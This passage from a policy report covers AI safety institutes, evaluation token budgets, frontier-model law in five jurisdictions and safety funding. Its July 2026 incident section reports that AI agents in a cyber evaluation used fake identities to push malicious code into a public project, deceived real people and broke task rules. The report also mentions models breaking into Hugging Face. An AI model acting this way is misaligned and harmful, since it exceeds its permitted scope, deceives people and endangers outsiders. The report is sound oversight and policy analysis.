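A government can also pressure companies without a statute. Japan's rules for buying generative AI require checks before release and again after a major update, though they bind only companies that sell to the government. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". By contrast, the Canadian expert said that Canada's voluntary code carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

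### Why good tests are expensive

Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, published in early July 2026, showed that low limits make the newest models look much weaker than they are.

Researchers at AISI gave models the same tasks with small, medium and very large token budgets. They then estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. On narrow cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A government that tested only with the smaller budget would badly underestimate what an attacker with more money could do.

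Longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A low token limit therefore stops an agent before it can finish the long, difficult attacks that worry governments most. One of AISI's simulated networks takes a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model broke into it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

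Tests with small token budgets also understate progress from one model to the next, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated rate of progress was about 60 percent higher with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Until November 2025 the limits had mattered much less, because many older models got stuck early and a larger budget mostly added to the cost.

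On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. More tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. AISI has confirmed the link between task length and tokens only for cyber and software tasks. An institute that specialised in medical advice might not need large token budgets.

The tokens are still affordable. In AISI's December 2026 tests of its hardest network, Zero Energy, the median attempt with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A hundred attempts would cost about $17,000, less than a tenth of the £145,000 a year that a researcher earns at the top of AISI's ordinary pay scale. That salary is low for the field, and many of the staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

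Testers also have to keep replacing their tests, because a test that the best models always pass cannot show which of them is stronger. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By December, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models had broken into the hardest network in every completed run. A set-up error had given them some extra access at the start, but an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

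An institute with C$10 million a year can pay for tokens, but it would struggle to pay a large team to keep designing new tests. It would do better to cover one or two risks well than to test every risk cheaply, and it could share the rest of the work with institutes abroad. Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, already saves other national institutes some of the cost. A small institute should also publish the token budget beside each score. If the score was still rising when the tokens ran out, readers would know that the model could do better. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheap ones, and small institutes would gain most if that worked.

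Even with better methods, safety institutes would need early access to models. When Anthropic announced Mythos, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it for safety testing.

### The July 2026 incident

Tests at full strength can put outsiders at risk. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. The five other models took no such actions in their 44 combined runs.

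The agents' task was to solve a challenge in a simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. Agents also tried to deceive other people directly, and some used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

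AISI itself had created some of the conditions for this. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as testers commonly did. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened. AISI is not yet sure when or to what extent the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

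AISI also had no system for watching the evaluation live. Its general security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, up to three days after it began, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, which staff must now justify rather than grant by default. It is introducing live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and planned an outside review by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

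Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that existing good practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. In its favour, it discovered the problem itself and published a detailed account. Smaller institutes will need the same precautions before they test models with the filters off, which is another requirement that is no lighter for a small institute than for a large one.

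### Advice or legal powers

British ministers have so far preferred to keep AISI advisory. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This is reasonable for most AI, but AISI exists to study the few most capable models, which are already in use by the time a health or financial regulator encounters them.

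A better argument for leaving AISI without legal powers is that companies are more willing to hand over unreleased models, and to switch off their filters, when the testers cannot punish them for what they find. A company that feared a fine would probably have its lawyers review every exchange and share as little as the law allowed. Voluntary testing is also quick, because nobody has to serve a legal notice or wait for an appeal. AISI obtained its agreements with the major developers without a statute, and legal powers might have made them harder to get.

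This arrangement is weak because a company or the US government can end it. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that after the access delays of 2024, a committee of MPs called on the next government to identify any developers that had refused access. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked frontier developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Dependence on the companies could also make an institute reluctant to embarrass them. Nobody has shown that AISI has softened a finding, but it keeps so much of its work private that outsiders would find it hard to tell.

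A statute could empower an institute to demand a model by a set date and order the developer to fix a dangerous fault. In a Commons debate in December 2025, one speaker called for a stronger statutory remit for AISI as part of a comprehensive AI bill (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). A statute could also set out the institute's duties to Parliament. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a requested meeting (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). An institute that withholds much of its research from the public should at least be available to the MPs who scrutinise the government.

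The best reply is Reynolds's warning that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed an AI law. If developers responded by launching in Britain months late, AISI would see their models later than it does under a voluntary agreement. A British statute also could not have stopped the White House from making its request in September. It could only have forced the developers to disobey either British law or their own government.

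Parliament could let a regulator demand access to any frontier model on sale in Britain and restrict its use if it proved dangerous, while AISI kept testing unreleased models by agreement with developers. The inspection clause that ministers tabled in October 2026 would provide some of these powers. Developers would still have a reason to cooperate early, because fixing a fault before launch is usually cheaper than fixing it after a regulator has found it. Some would become more guarded if they thought AISI might pass its findings to the regulator. The powers are probably worth that drawback, because hospitals and banks increasingly rely on these models and the government now has no dependable way to act on a bad test result.

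Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to support the growth of British companies that check AI systems for customers, by helping to set requirements that the national accreditation service could then certify. The government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, so the plan would serve growth as well as safety. But it would require a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and it would take up the time of the same hundred or so specialists. It would also give the government no information about unreleased models.

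## What the law requires of companies that build models

A safety institute that relies on voluntary agreements sees only the models that developers choose to show it, whereas a law can oblige developers to test their models, hand over documents and report accidents. But much AI law applies to the organisations that use AI rather than the companies that build it. These use-based rules may require a hospital to check a diagnostic tool for errors, or a bank to explain why its software refused a loan. Model-level rules instead give the developer duties based on what its model can do, whoever uses it later.

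Rules on how AI is used, such as those for hospitals and banks, do not cover dangers that arise in a developer's own tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Only a duty on OpenAI itself could have required it to test the models more safely or report the incident promptly.

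### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these rules. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched the statutes, decrees, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions for provisions aimed at general-purpose AI. They looked at four areas of governance:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- evaluating models and checking claims about them
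- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The database contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Most legal databases leave the same blank for a country with no rule and a country nobody has checked. This one records a "confirmed absence" if a complete search found nothing in one of the four areas and an outside expert reviewed the findings for that jurisdiction without pointing to a missing document. If the search could not be finished, the area is marked as uncertain.

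Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 percent) are binding. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea eight. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide rules that require developers to assess the risks of their models. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

The paper is inconsistent about evaluation. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed count includes one such requirement, Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. The abstract is closer to the truth, because Article 30 only requires companies to make an effort to have "high-impact" AI verified or certified in advance. High-impact AI means systems for sensitive fields such as health care and lending. A frontier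 model developer could comply with Article 30 without testing for dangerous capabilities.

Most prohibitions also target uses of AI. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. An authority can test for a capability before a model's release, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. More than half of the prohibitions also don't specify who should detect breaches.

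The study has several limits. It leaves out industrial policy, including subsidies and computing programmes, so it cannot show whether governments that spend more on promotion legislate less on safety. It also leaves out defence and companies' voluntary commitments. It describes legal texts rather than what companies and regulators do, and it counts a vague recommendation and a strict duty as one provision each. The researchers based their framework partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores so well. They used AI translation to help them read Korean texts, and checked the translations by translating them back and consulting experts. The study's cut-off date was three days before the EU could enforce its rules on models.

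The table gives the position of five jurisdictions in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Main measure | Binding safety duties for frontier developers | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, including France | AI Act, 2024 | Yes, normally above 10²⁵ operations of training compute | In force; the EU has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Framework Act, 2025, and its decree | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations if a model meets two further conditions | In force; grace period on fines due to end in January 2027 |
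| Canada | Privacy and online safety measures | None | Government introduced a privacy bill in June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators and sector laws | None | No AI bill; ministers tabled an inspection clause in October 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | None | In force, without penalties |

### The EU's rules, which also bind France

France has no binding law of its own on general-purpose models. Its rules come from the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state and also covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU. The duties increase with the power of the model.

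Every provider of a general-purpose model has had some duties since August 2025. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of free, open models can skip some of the documentation unless the model is among the most powerful. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

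If a company uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence.

The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing like that done by AISI's red teams. The act does not specify a passing score for these tests. The provider must also assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

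The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. A company that signs this chapter must write a safety framework and examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also describe measurable levels of risk and explain which ones it will accept.

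The company then tests the model against that framework. The tests can include measuring how much the model adds to what a person could already do, a method that Schwab and colleagues found in only one other document, from Britain's AISI. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced it. The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. After a serious incident, the deadline for the first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

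These steps resemble the promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Each company still decides which risks are acceptable, but it must now justify that decision to a regulator. The code is weaker on near misses, where something almost went badly wrong. The developer judges whether a near miss undermines its case that the model is safe, so the AI Office may never hear of one.

Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the act, while other companies must find another way. In 2026 the EU abolished the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry. Official technical standards would give companies a firmer legal presumption of compliance, but none exists yet for general-purpose models. A developer that refuses to sign therefore still has to evaluate its models, but has more room to argue about how to do it.

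The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to fix it or take it off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

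A reporting duty does not guarantee that the regulator hears about an incident first. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports. OpenAI may not have broken the law, since the incident happened before enforcement began and the legal definition of a serious incident may not have covered it. But the AI Office still has good reason to ask developers about their internal tests rather than wait for reports.

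### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act and reduce its cost to business. Its main delays are to the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for credit, which will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

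The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on model developers, but certain companies now report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of going through national authorities. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Omnibus also added a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, including "nudification" apps.

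Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes to it "more cosmetic than real". In her view, they mainly gave Brussels more time. National governments needed more time too, since by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for enforcement, although the deadline had been August 2025.

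The delay therefore did limited damage to frontier safety, because it gave more time to hospitals, employers and their suppliers but not to the handful of companies that train the most powerful models. Starting with developers is sensible, since a central office can supervise a few of them more easily than 27 governments can supervise thousands of users. However, the delay leaves people with less protection against biased hiring tools until the end of 2027.

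### South Korea's single law for promotion and safety

South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of a Trust Foundation, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers both AI promotion and safety. It directs the government to support training data, data centres, skilled workers and small companies. It also gives the country's safety institute a legal basis and imposes duties on companies. The science ministry administers most of the act and is also paying domestic teams to build national models.

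Parliament has continued to amend the law to promote AI. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products and services first when they buy, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The same amendments provide support for people who have difficulty using AI. The state was encouraging its own agencies to buy more AI while it was not yet fining companies that broke the rules.

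The act places three main sets of duties on companies. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output. Companies that supply high-impact AI must manage its risks, keep people in charge and be able to explain its decisions. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to respond to safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry.

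A South Korean presidential decree defines the most powerful systems as those that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, are at the state of the art, and could have severe effects. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower and works as a presumption. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would normally have safety duties in France but not in South Korea.

Schwab and colleagues used the same threshold as the Korean act to identify frontier developers. According to published estimates, no company headquartered in South Korea had reached it by 30 July 2026, so for now the strictest Korean duties can apply only to foreign companies. The duties therefore put little burden on domestic industry, but the ministry has to enforce them against companies whose engineers and records are abroad. The act requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in South Korea, which is meant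 to make enforcement easier.

The act does not name catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control, although its general duty to assess risk could include them. It also creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The closest equivalent is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, which say that banks and other financial companies should immediately tell their supervisor about an AI incident that might spread through the financial system. These guidelines do not apply to the company that built the model. In July 2026 the government was consulting on a further rule for developers above the compute threshold, which could fill part of this gap.

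The law's penalties are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and a developer that neglects its safety duties faces a fine only if it then disobeys an order from the ministry. The government has also promised companies a grace period until January 2027. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government in December for another extension, arguing that it would be wrong to fine companies before the detailed criteria are final. Small companies and start-ups also said they were not ready.

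Critics of South Korea's AI Basic Act have a point about high-impact AI. In November, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee said the act leaves it unclear which companies have which duties, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). The lawyer also said that victims lack a clear way to get compensation when an AI agent causes an accident by itself. A start-up may not know whether its recruitment software counts as high-impact, and may be unable to afford good legal advice.

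This argument does not work for the compute threshold. A company that spends enough to train a model with 10²⁶ operations knows roughly how many it used and can hire lawyers. The government could extend the grace period for small companies and high-impact systems but let it end for frontier developers, much as the EU did with the Omnibus. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, prefers the gentler approach and sees South Korea's first year, with guidance ahead of punishment, as a possible example for other countries (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). AWS sells AI services in many of those countries, so it would benefit if they agreed.

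### Canada after the failure of AIDA

Canada tried but failed to pass a general AI law. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy. AIDA would have regulated "high-impact systems" but left the government to define them later, which drew heavy criticism. In late 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the government proposed amendments that would have added duties for companies that make general-purpose systems. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished bills.

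Mark Carney's government did not bring AIDA back. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, argued in June 2025 that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and needed to make sure its economy benefited. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that a general AI law was unlikely because the government's priority was turning research into commercial products.

Ottawa has turned to narrower laws. In two weeks of June 2026, it published its AI strategy and introduced bills on privacy and on keeping children under 16 off social media (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). The privacy bill, C-36, would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion*). It also covers surveillance pricing,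 in which companies use personal data to decide what to charge each customer. Solomon wanted to be "super careful" about that subject, and the rules are unlikely to take effect before 2028 (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028*).

In September Solomon repeated that Canada would also get a digital regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). In November he expressed concern about the frontier of AI and said that "our number one priority is Canadian safety" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

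These measures could affect a developer that trains its models on Canadians' personal data or offers a chatbot to children. But privacy law governs whether a company may use the data, and a model trained on lawful data could still help someone attack a power station. Even a regulator with strong enforcement powers could not make a developer test for that risk without a separate legal duty to enforce.

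### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain relies on its existing regulators. In 2023 the Conservative government asked them to apply five general principles to AI in their own fields, so the medicines regulator deals with medical AI and the financial regulator with AI in banks. Labour promised in its manifesto to add binding rules for the most powerful models. Once in government, it repeated the promise more cautiously in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament, but it has not introduced a bill.

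Schwab and colleagues found 12 binding provisions on AI in UK law, more than in South Korea. All 12 come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which deal with harmful content and criminal conduct. None of the provisions imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model, so these laws cannot make a developer assess whether its next model might escape human control.

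Jonathan Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to the newest models, and told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that no single country could solve the problem with its own law. He pointed out that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China, according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). Constantin reports that MI6 and the prime minister had both issued warnings in the week before the interview.

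Reynolds was responding to calls for a law to slow frontier AI down, but rules for models can take other forms. A duty to report accidents, for example, would not slow developers much. The inspection clause that ministers tabled in October would let officials inspect, but it would not give developers a standing duty to assess risks or report incidents. Ministers have also disagreed about which risks the rules should address, as Breese reported, and this makes a broad AI bill harder to write.

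Members of Parliament have pressed for more, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel has put forward a bill on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A backbencher's bill seldom becomes law without government help, and Reynolds's comments suggest this one will not get it.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the cross-party Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee says Britain lacks statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on safety claims and a power to stop a dangerous system. It also wants better protection for whistleblowers and stronger safeguards before companies release models that they cannot later recall. Like the RUSI contributors, it argues that people will use AI widely only if they trust it.

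### Japan's promotion law

Japan's AI Promotion Act, a national law passed in 2025, has no penalties. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy and support research, skills and computing. Companies have a general responsibility to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give guidance to the company involved. The law has no compute threshold and does not require developers to test models before releasing them.

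Japan's government wants the country to be one of the easiest places in the world to develop and use AI, and it thinks existing laws can deal with most harm. Schwab and colleagues found 25 provisions on general-purpose AI in Japan, none of them in binding law. Companies tend to obey ministry guidance anyway. The study's Japanese expert gave as the prime example the screening of telecommunications suppliers for national security, where officials issued guidance without naming the company they meant and everyone understood which one it was.

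That method works on companies that depend on good relations with a Japanese ministry. It probably has less effect on an American developer that sells to Japanese customers over the internet. It also makes it hard for the public or a court to tell what the ministry expected.

### The case for duties on developers

Leicht goes further than the ministers who want to wait. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, middle powers never had much ability to restrain frontier development through domestic law, and trying to do so now harms them. He wants them to regulate how people use AI instead.

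Compute thresholds also become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. A model below the threshold this year may be more dangerous than one that was above it two years ago, so governments must keep revising the threshold. South Korea's three conditions give developers two more things to dispute than a compute threshold alone would.

The best argument for regulating developers is that only they can fix many of the problems. For example, a company's choices about training data and safety training largely determine whether a model will produce sexual images of children, and those choices affect every product built on the model. A school that buys such a product cannot retrain the model and may have no way to discover the fault. A single legal duty on the developer can therefore replace separate efforts by thousands of customers,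 most of whom know far less about the model.

Model-level rules would also give governments information earlier. Without a duty to report, a country may learn about a dangerous failure from the news or from its own victims. Schwab and colleagues point out that no jurisdiction they studied has a body responsible for combining reports from different companies, so even the EU could miss a fault that appears in several models.

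Reynolds is right that Britain could not control how the world's companies train their models, but it could set conditions for selling those models in Britain, as it does for foreign cars and medicines. His fear of losing access is most convincing for a law that banned or delayed models. It is much less convincing for a duty to send British officials the risk assessments and incident reports that developers already have to prepare for the EU, because sending them would add little work. Having no AI law does not guarantee access either, since Britain had none in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

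A short statute like this would close only some of the committee's ten gaps, and it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. But Canada and Japan could pass similar statutes without first defining every high-risk use of AI, a task that has delayed much of the EU and Korean legislation.

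## Whether competitiveness crowds out safety capacity

Crowding out means a state has less safety capacity than it would otherwise have because it is pursuing competitiveness. A small safety budget does not prove this, since a government may also spend little on testing because it has few experts, doubts the risks or expects Britain's AISI to do the work for everyone. If a government would have done no more for safety even with no AI industry to promote, crowding out has not occurred in that country.

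Nobody can observe that alternative history. But competitiveness could crowd out safety by four routes, and each would leave different evidence:

- Money and staff: promotion uses up funds or specialists that safety work would otherwise get. This is doubtful if safety budgets grow at least as fast as promotion budgets.
- Law: ministers delay or weaken duties on developers because they fear losing investment or access to models. A strict law in a country that is also courting developers would count against this.
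- The official agenda: growth pushes risk out of summits and out of the remits of public bodies. This does little harm if the testers carry on with the same work.
- Closeness to companies: a government that wants a developer's investment goes easy on it. Official findings that embarrass such a developer would count against this.

### When two states undercut each other

The usual fear is a race to the bottom, with each state weakening its rules to take investment from the others. A simple game shows when that would happen. Two states, A and B, compete for AI investment worth 10 units, and each gets 5 if their rules are the same. Either state can require developers to let it test their models. The reduction in risk is worth 3 units to that state. If only one state requires testing, part of its investment moves to the other. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

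| | 4 units of investment would move | 1 unit would move |
|---|---|---|
| Both require testing | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Only A requires testing | 4, 9 | 7, 6 |
| Only B requires testing | 9, 4 | 6, 7 |
| Neither requires testing | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Suppose that 4 units would move from A to B if only A required testing, and from B to A if only B did. If B requires testing, A gets 8 by requiring it too and 9 by not requiring it. If B does not require testing, A gets 4 by requiring it and 5 by not requiring it. A is better off without the requirement whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both drop it. Each then gets 5 instead of the 8 it would have got if both had kept it.

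If only 1 unit of investment would move, A does better by requiring testing whether or not B does. It gets 8 rather than 6 when B requires testing, and 7 rather than 5 when B does not. Both states therefore keep the requirement. In general, a state keeps the requirement when testing is worth more to it than the investment that would move because of the requirement.

Electricity, talent and market size can all keep x low. Large electricity users are queuing for grid connections in Britain. If a testing rule drove one away, another could take its connection and the country would lose little, although some projects in the queue are too speculative to be real replacements. Talent has a similar effect, because a laboratory that left London would lose many of its researchers. The EU's market size matters because its AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU wherever their developers train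 them, so a company cannot escape the act by putting its data centre elsewhere.

France's experience suggests that AI rules often have little effect on investment. Developers there face the strictest rules of any middle power, yet investors pledged roughly €100 billion for AI and data centres in the country in 2026. Its supply of nuclear electricity probably mattered more to them than the EU's AI Act did. But the EU gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026, so the next few years will be a better test.

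Ministers have to guess how much investment a testing rule would drive away, and companies have a reason to exaggerate the amount. If a government believed an empty threat to move investment elsewhere, it would drop the rule even though the investment would have stayed.

The payoffs change if one state's tests protect both, which is realistic when companies sell the same model everywhere. With 1 unit of investment at stake, a state that tests alone gets 7, while the other gets 9 because it has the safety benefit as well as the extra investment. Each state would test if the other did not, but would prefer the other to do it. Even if no investment could move, the cost of running the tests would give the second state a reason not to test. Some middle powers may therefore have small safety institutes because Britain has a large one, rather than because they are competing for data centres.

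### The British package of October 2026

Britain published enough figures in October 2026 to test the money route. Four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four security programmes:

- £165 million for biosecurity, made up of £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing treatments
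- £120 million more for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve Britain's cyber defences

These come to £415 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the other items with a stated total, including support for companies, a chip-design academy and an institute to study AI's economic effects, and got £206 million. That makes £621 million in all. The government did not publish an overall total, and most news reports rounded the sum to £600 million.

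The share of this money that went to safety depends on the definition.

| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of £621m |
|---|---|---|
| AISI only | £120m | 19% |
| AISI and biosecurity | £285m | 46% |
| All four security programmes | £415m | 67% |
| Everything on the list | £621m | 100% |

Dunya News reported the whole package under the headline *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), although the package included money for chip design and local business.

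On Budget day John Healey, the chancellor, raised the total again, to more than £700 million according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). The additions included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will respond to incidents and watch for AI agents that escape their controls, and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils. These bring the security items to £479 million, close to the £500 million the prime minister claimed a month later.

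AISI and the agentic unit most clearly count as safety capacity, because their job is to find dangerous AI behaviour or respond to it. Together they get £160 million, about 23 percent of the £685 million in itemised spending. The biosecurity lab will first work on detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines faster, which would be worth funding even if AI did not make biological weapons easier to build. The Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber companies, which is as much industrial policy as defence.

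The other programmes are still useful. Better vaccines and stronger networks limit the damage a dangerous model can do, and Britain can pay for them without any developer's permission. That is an advantage for a country that cannot control how American companies train their models. But ministers will not learn from these programmes what the next model can do, and the programmes give no one the power to delay it.

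Ministers have promised just under £5 for sovereign AI for every £1 for AISI, down from nearly £7 before October, assuming all of AISI's new £120 million arrives by 2029–30. AISI already had £240 million for the four years to 2029–30, so the new money would bring its total to £360 million. Ministers had already promised £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, and the October package added £120 million. Ingham (2026) reports in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* that the Sovereign AI Fund got £60 million of this and its scheme for buying research got the other £60 million. Comparing the £1.6 billion with only the new money for AISI gives a ratio of more than 13 to 1, but this is slightly unfair because it sets a single increase against a total that the government built up over more than a year.

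British announcements often cite another £1.6 billion, which is easy to confuse with this one. UKRI, the country's largest public research funder, plans to spend that sum on AI, and UKPOL, an archive of political statements, gives the period as 2026 to 2030. Adding it would raise the ratio to about 9 to 1 but might count some money twice, since UKRI delivers part of the work on behalf of the science ministry.

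A supercomputer costs far more than a team of testers, so equal spending on promotion and safety would not be a sensible goal. The trend is more informative, and it counts against crowding out, because AISI's funding grew alongside funding for promotion and recently grew faster. In June 2025 the government set aside £2 billion to carry out its AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million of it, or 12 percent, was for AISI. AISI's share of the October 2026 list was 19 percent.

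Staffing may limit safety capacity more than funding does, because AI companies pay far more than the civil service. The biosecurity lab, the vulnerability centre and the agentic unit will all need some of the same skills as AISI. If they recruit from AISI, it will lose capacity mainly to other safety programmes rather than to the push for competitiveness.

### Canada, South Korea and France

Canada fits the claim better. Its safety institute launched in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, while its computing strategy of the same year was worth C$2 billion, forty times as much. In October 2026 the government promised up to C$1.6 billion for shares in Cohere. The government has also said it will expand the institute, but nothing it has announced suggests an increase on that scale.

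The priorities in Canada's 2026 strategy also suggest that competitiveness crowds out safety capacity. Marijan, in *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, writes that the strategy "largely treats AI as a domestic economic challenge" and overlooks the risk that competition between states will speed up unsafe deployment. But her criticism is mostly about diplomacy and military AI, and she supports the aim of depending less on American companies. The gap between the testing and computing budgets also existed from the start, so the government may never have thought testing was its job, or it may have given up testing to pay for computing.

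The total that South Korea's president proposed for AI in 2026 does not show the safety institute's funding separately, so nobody can calculate safety's share from it. French figures are even less useful, because a budget for INESIA, the French evaluation body, would leave out most of the experts involved, who are employed by other agencies. The €109 billion pledged in 2025 was not the French state's money, so the state could not have spent it on testing.

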